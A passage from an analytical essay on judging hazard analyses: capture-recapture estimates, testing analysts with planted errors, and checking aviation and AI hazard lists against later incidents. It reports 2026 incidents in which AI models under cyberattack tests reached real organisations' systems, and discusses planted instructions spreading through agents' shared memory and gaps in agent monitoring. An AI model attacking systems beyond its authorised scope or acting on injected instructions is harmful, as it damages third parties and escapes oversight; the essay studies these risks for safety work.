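These estimates use the simpler formula n₁n₂/m. By the end, each contractor appeared to have found over 85 per cent of the hazards, but both had missed some ordinary ones along the way. One listed excessive vibration but missed inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse.

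Caseley and colleagues treat the common standard and similar methods as reasons for confidence in the comparison. These make the comparison fairer but the estimate less reliable. Both contractors used HAZOP and checklists, so both could easily have missed any hazard that isn't on the usual checklists. The estimate of 46.9 is therefore better understood as a minimum.

The comparison was useful even without the estimate, because the ministry told the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed. It also showed that the contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two of the rest, one contractor said "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

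Experience doesn't guarantee a complete list either. In one earlier experiment that the paper reviews, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

### What carries over to planned AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which several teams independently analyse the same planned frontier AI system. In the nearest equivalent, Tetteh and colleagues had five AI models carry out STPA on an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the researchers repeated the analyses with four of the models, the number of entries usually changed very little.

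A company that ran one model twice could easily mistake this stability for completeness. Two runs of the same model are likely to miss the same hazards, so they aren't independent. If each run listed 100 hazards and they shared 95, the formula would give an estimated total of about 105, even if another model or a person could find hundreds more.

Automatic matching can cause the opposite mistake by understating how much analyses agree. Tetteh and colleagues found that the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower when a program compared the words in two analyses than when one compared their meanings. An early version of their tool reported total disagreement between models only because the models had used different names for the same controllers.

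Red-teaming, in which people search a finished AI model for weaknesses, may also give results that are hard to reproduce, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The findings can change with who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they make.

As in the hospital studies, a single team's list will probably be incomplete, and a second team can extend it with fairly little effort. At the warfarin service, the two-hour session added about 38 risks to the FMEA group's 72. I wouldn't transfer the percentages, though, because the hospital staff were analysing work they did every day, while analysts of a planned AI system have to imagine much of it. The defence contractors at least had an official list of what the equipment must do. Two teams that start from an AI company's announcements may fill the gaps differently and end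 up analysing different systems.

A good trial would therefore have two parts. In the first, every team would get the same written scenario, so that any differences between their results came from the search for hazards. In the second, the teams would get only the published plans and write their own scenarios, which would test the whole procedure.

Capture-recapture is harder to apply to AI. It needs a fixed set of hazards, but a developer may change its plan while the teams are working. In the defence project, abandoning some optional features removed eight hazards from the combined list. AI safety analysts also tend to read the same papers and may use the same language models, which makes their lists less independent. A large overlap between their lists would therefore be only mildly reassuring, though a small one would still be a clear warning that they had missed many hazards.

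### Testing the analysts directly

Another approach is to test whether people understand the system well enough to notice what is wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed such tests for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They worry that a safety document, especially one written by AI, can look coherent when nobody really understands it. Their example is a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people.

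In one test, the decision-maker writes down a prediction and a level of confidence before each red-team result arrives. Any surprise should correspond to a gap they had already admitted. In another, an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them secret until the test. For example, the agent's overseers might have half as much capacity, or someone might install a new model version without validating it. The decision-maker must predict how the hazards would shift and which safety claims would weaken, and passes if at least five answers are correct or well reasoned.

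The expert also plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis. The decision-maker must find and explain all of them without knowing how many there are, but is not penalized for a well-argued false alarm. The decision-maker also spends 90 minutes searching for new problems, using a set of guide words and no AI assistance, and must produce at least two credible objections that nobody has recorded.

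Barrett and colleagues have designed these tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Preparing the material made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on, which is modest evidence in the material's favour.

Analysts of planned systems could take the same tests with some changes. Their predictions can't be checked until a prototype produces results, but the test with withheld changes needs only a written design. At the company with the shared memory, the expert might reveal that the copies can now also send each other messages. A good analyst should realise that restoring an old version of the memory would no longer be enough to remove a planted instruction, because one copy could pass it directly to another. The weakness of this test is that an analyst who overlooks the same consequence as the expert will still pass, because the expert's answer is the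 standard.

Planting errors makes it possible to measure how many a reviewer misses, because whoever planted them knows the total. The results can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors remain. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and 12 genuine ones, there are probably about 20 genuine errors in all, so about eight remain. This assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find. Experts may well plant errors that are easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

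Two or three planted errors are too few to judge a reviewer's ability. A reviewer who finds 70 per cent of errors would find all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), while one who finds 95 per cent would miss at least one about one time in seven. To compare its analysts, a company would have to plant many more errors across several analyses and calculate the share each person found.

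## Whether foreseen hazards came about

Teams can agree on a hazard that never causes harm, or all miss one that does, so the way to judge an analysis is to compare it with events years later. The Future Aviation Safety Team has done this with its catalogue of changes, and a series of AI incidents in 2026 allows a smaller test.

### The aviation check

Smith and colleagues used a public database to list every fatal accident between 2004 and 2014 that involved a commercial aeroplane with a maximum take-off weight above 5,700 kilograms. After they excluded military, air ambulance, agricultural and positioning flights, 247 accidents remained. They consulted sources such as investigation reports and trade magazines for each accident, then assigned it up to three changes from the catalogue that seemed relevant to the sequence of events.

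They linked 178 accidents, or 72 per cent, to at least one change. For the other 69, either no change seemed relevant or they had too little information. They linked 43 of the 120 changes to at least one accident and the other 77 to none. Reliance on automation was linked to 40 accidents. The experts had ranked it first beforehand, and a news report that Learmount wrote just after the ranking ended confirms this.

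Some early warnings about automation were quite specific. *Categories of Change and Individual Precursor Circumstances Affecting The International Aviation System* (Smith, 2000), an August 2000 version of the catalogue, noted that aircraft systems increasingly reconfigure themselves after a failure without having alerted the crew to the first signs of trouble. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam. Its crew did not know that a faulty altimeter had triggered an automatic reduction in thrust. But the same catalogue entry mentions recent accidents that had already raised concerns about automation, so the experts were partly extrapolating from a known problem.

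### What a link shows

Smith and colleagues conclude that changes in the catalogue were "directly implicated" in most fatal accidents. Their method doesn't support this because, as they explain, a link between a change and an accident doesn't mean the change caused the accident or contributed to it.

A long list will also produce many links by chance. Suppose each of the 120 changes had a 1 per cent chance of seeming relevant to any given accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one seemed relevant would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent, which is almost exactly the share of accidents that the team linked to a change. The links the team found were concentrated in a few changes, so it wasn't choosing at random. But broad entries are also easy to link to accidents, and the Future Aviation Safety Team's *Areas of Change list* includes "Language barriers in aviation"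 and "Growth in aviation system throughput".

The change linked to the most accidents, 48, was "Socio-economic and political crises affecting aviation". Nearly all of these accidents involved African operators. Smith and colleagues cite figures showing that passengers on airlines from the 30 poorest jurisdictions were 57 times as likely to die as those on airlines from the 30 richest. This finding is important for safety, but poverty and weak oversight were not new in 2004, so these links are weak evidence that anyone foresaw a change.

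Another 44 accidents had links to low-cost airlines. The Future Aviation Safety Team's catalogue entry, *Operation of low-cost airlines*, is mostly about large budget carriers such as easyJet and suggests that they may be safer than their traditional competitors. The accidents involved small airlines with 3 to 15 aircraft, so someone who had used the entry to decide which airlines to monitor would have chosen the wrong ones.

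The check also had no baseline for its results. Most modern airliners rely on automation on safe flights too, so 40 accidents out of 247 could be more or fewer than one would expect. For cargo aircraft, the team found 39 links, about 16 per cent of the accidents. But Smith had noted in 2000 that freighters made up about 22 per cent of the commercial aircraft destroyed in accidents during the 1990s. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who read the accident record would have put cargo on the list.

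### Which list did the team test?

The test covered the 120 changes on the Future Aviation Safety Team's list when the team wrote the paper, although both the paper and the team's website describe it as a check on changes identified in 2004. The team regularly audits the list and looks for new changes to add, according to a companion paper, *Aviation Safety Concerns for the Future* (Smith, Roelen and den Hertog, 2016).

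At least one of the nine most frequently linked changes was not on the list in 2004. The Future Aviation Safety Team's *Increasing reliance on procedural solutions for operational safety*, which has links to 19 accidents in the study, is marked "Added March 2014". Most of the study's accidents had already happened by then. The team's *Decreasing availability of qualified maintenance staff at stations other than home base* gives the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash as a possible example, so someone wrote or revised that entry after the crash.

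Two earlier documents allow a rough comparison: the August 2000 list and the Future Aviation Safety Team's *Generic Session #2* (2009), which gives the 20 changes that the experts ranked highest in early 2001.

| Change in the 2016 check | Accidents linked | In the August 2000 list | In the 2001 top 20 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Socio-economic and political crises | 48 | No | No |
| Low-cost airlines | 44 | Yes | No |
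| Small organisations with ageing aircraft | 42 | Ageing aircraft in general | 9th, in general form |
| Reliance on automation | 40 | On the flight deck | 1st |
| Cargo aircraft | 39 | Yes | No |
| Reliance on procedures | 19 | No | No |
| Tired crews under economic pressure | 16 | No close match | No |
| Pilots moving quickly to complex aircraft | 10 | No close match | No |
| Too few maintenance staff away from base | 8 | General shortage of staff | 10th, in general form |

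The original automation entry covered only the flight deck. By January 2013 the Future Aviation Safety Team had widened it to include air traffic control, maintenance and dispatch, which made the entry easier to link to an accident.

If the entries on crises and procedures were both missing in 2004, the result could be much weaker. The two entries have 67 links between them. If none of the accidents they link to had another link, the number of linked accidents would fall from 178 (72 per cent) to 111 (45 per cent), and if all of them did, it would not change. The paper doesn't list the links for each accident, so readers can't work out the true figure.

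Four of the five most frequently linked changes appear in the 2000 list in some form, but only two were in its top 20. The list's second-ranked change, new concepts for managing airspace, is not among the nine in the table, so it was linked to eight accidents at most. The ranking differed from the accident record partly because the experts were asked to give extra weight, in the first round of sorting, to changes with poorly understood effects, and people already understood the dangers of cargo flights fairly well.

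Updating a hazard catalogue is sensible, but it makes the catalogue unsuitable for a later test. The Future Aviation Safety Team's *Smaller organizations and owners operating aging aircraft* now lists the types of aircraft in the 42 accidents linked to it, and the team's *Socio-economic and political crises affecting aviation* cites the check's result as evidence. A test of the current entries against the same accidents would wrongly count them as predictions of events that were known when the entries were updated.

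### A stronger design

A better check would have five parts:

1. **A dated list.** The analysts deposit their hazards with someone outside the team, who makes sure that nobody changes them.
2. **A matching rule.** Each entry states in advance what would count as the hazard coming about, and gives an example of something similar that would not.
3. **Independent coders.** At least two people who did not write the list compare it with later incidents, without seeing each other's answers.
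4. **A rival list.** Someone else produces the same number of entries by a cheaper method, such as copying the most common types of past incident. The coders see both lists mixed together and don't know which entry came from which.
5. **A count of errors.** The coders report incidents that matched no entry, as well as entries that matched no incident.

For the company whose agents share a memory, the matching rule could require that text from an outsider entered the memory and changed what another copy of the agent did. An incident in which a copy followed instructions on a hostile web page but wrote nothing to the memory would not count.

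Suppose 25 incidents occur in the two years after the analysts deposit their list. The coders might get these results:

| | Analysts' list | List copied from past incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entries | 40 | 40 |
| Incidents matched | 15 | 12 |
| Incidents that only this list matched | 5 | 2 |
| Entries that matched nothing | 30 | 24 |

The analysts' method matched 15 of the 25 incidents, only three more than the 12 that the low-effort list matched. It also produced more apparent false alarms. It may still be worth the extra effort if the five incidents that only it matched were the serious ones. Eight incidents matched neither list, and these are the best place to look for a weakness in both methods.

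The coders should also apply the lists to periods when nothing went wrong. If an entry such as "staff rely heavily on agents" fits every ordinary week as well as the week of an incident, it doesn't help explain the incident.

Researchers could still do much of this for aviation. The dated list from August 2000 survives, the accident database is public, and coders from outside the team could match entries on the list to accidents in the database. The researchers would have to choose the matching rule after the accidents had happened, which is a weakness, but they could at least write the rule down before looking at any of the accidents.

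### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Of the 120 changes in the aviation catalogue, 77 had no link to a fatal accident. Some of them, such as new hypersonic aircraft, had not yet arrived. Others may never have been dangerous. For the rest, regulators or manufacturers may have dealt with the hazard in time, which was the purpose of the analysis.

Simply counting the foreseen hazards that came about makes an analysis look worse when people act on it. Suppose a company lists 20 hazards and fixes ten of them. Over the next two years, four of the other ten come about and none of the fixed ones do. The analysis appears to have been right about 20 per cent of the hazards, but it was right about 40 per cent of those that nobody fixed. If the company had fixed all 20 and every fix had worked, the analysis would have scored zero.

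It helps to count only the hazards that nobody fixed. But companies usually fix the most likely and most serious hazards first, so the remaining ones will make the analysis look worse than it was.

An analyst can defend any false alarm by saying that somebody must have prevented the hazard. A company should accept this explanation only if there is a record of what it changed in response to the warning, and some sign that the hazard would otherwise have occurred. For example, a filter on the shared memory might have blocked planted instructions twelve times. If there are no such near misses, engineers can remove the safeguard from a copy of the system and see whether the hazard appears, provided that the copy is isolated. This test is much easier to run on software than on aircraft.

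### The incidents of 2026

Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had entered real organisations' systems (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). Meta and Google have since confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

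Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a fuller account of the first three incidents and covers a fourth that the company found in August. The same outside partner built all the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in released models.

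This is close to an interaction hazard. A model ordered to attack can't reach a real organisation without an internet connection, and such a connection is ordinary for a model doing harmless work. The false description removed another protection, because a model that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back, though a correctly informed model might have attacked anyway.

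These incidents would count as a success for hazard analysis only if a document written before they happened named the combination. The study of coding agents by Carlucci and colleagues, published in June 2026, does not clearly do so. A coder with a loose matching rule could count an unintended internet connection as an example of the study's first hazard, an agent with excessive permissions. A coder with a strict rule would also require the false description, which does not appear in any of the study's eight hazards. A third coder might exclude security tests because the study covered only coding agents. It is still unclear whether any other analysis named the combination in advance.

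The fourth incident happened in January 2026, five months before the study appeared, so the study could not have predicted it. But Anthropic didn't discover it until August. An analyst who had named the hazard in June could not have known that it had already come about, and should get credit for finding it.

In hindsight, the five-step check on safety assumptions seems well suited to the problem. The safeguard was an isolated test environment, and the assumption was that it had no internet connection. Someone could have tested this by trying to reach an outside address before each run. But the assumption is easier to identify now that it has failed, and a team might not have listed it in 2025.

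Anthropic's search also shows how long it can take to establish what happened. Its first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident in that set while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A count of false alarms made at the beginning of August would have relied on an incomplete record. Most companies have probably never searched their records this thoroughly.

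Inspections can reveal problems before they cause an incident. In October 2026 METR reported that a review with inside access had found gaps in what one company's monitoring of its AI agents covered. Carlucci and colleagues, working from public documents, mostly found missing owners and unstated quantities instead. The review suggests that outsiders can miss a whole type of gap, although it did not directly test Carlucci and colleagues' findings.

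### Grading a scenario

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its *AI 2027* scenario with the events of 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months.

In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply the other way, to earlier dates. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the writer with the earliest forecast gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

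Like the aviation team, the group graded its own work, but it had a better starting point because its scenario was public and dated. However, it mostly graded the pace of progress rather than the hazards in the scenario. To test those, someone would have to extract each hazard, write a rule for what counts as a match, and wait for the system the hazard depends on.

The changes in the forecasts matter more for the order in which work is done. A company that expected an automated researcher in 2029 might have planned to train people to check its results during 2028. If the new forecast is right, the system would arrive before that training began.
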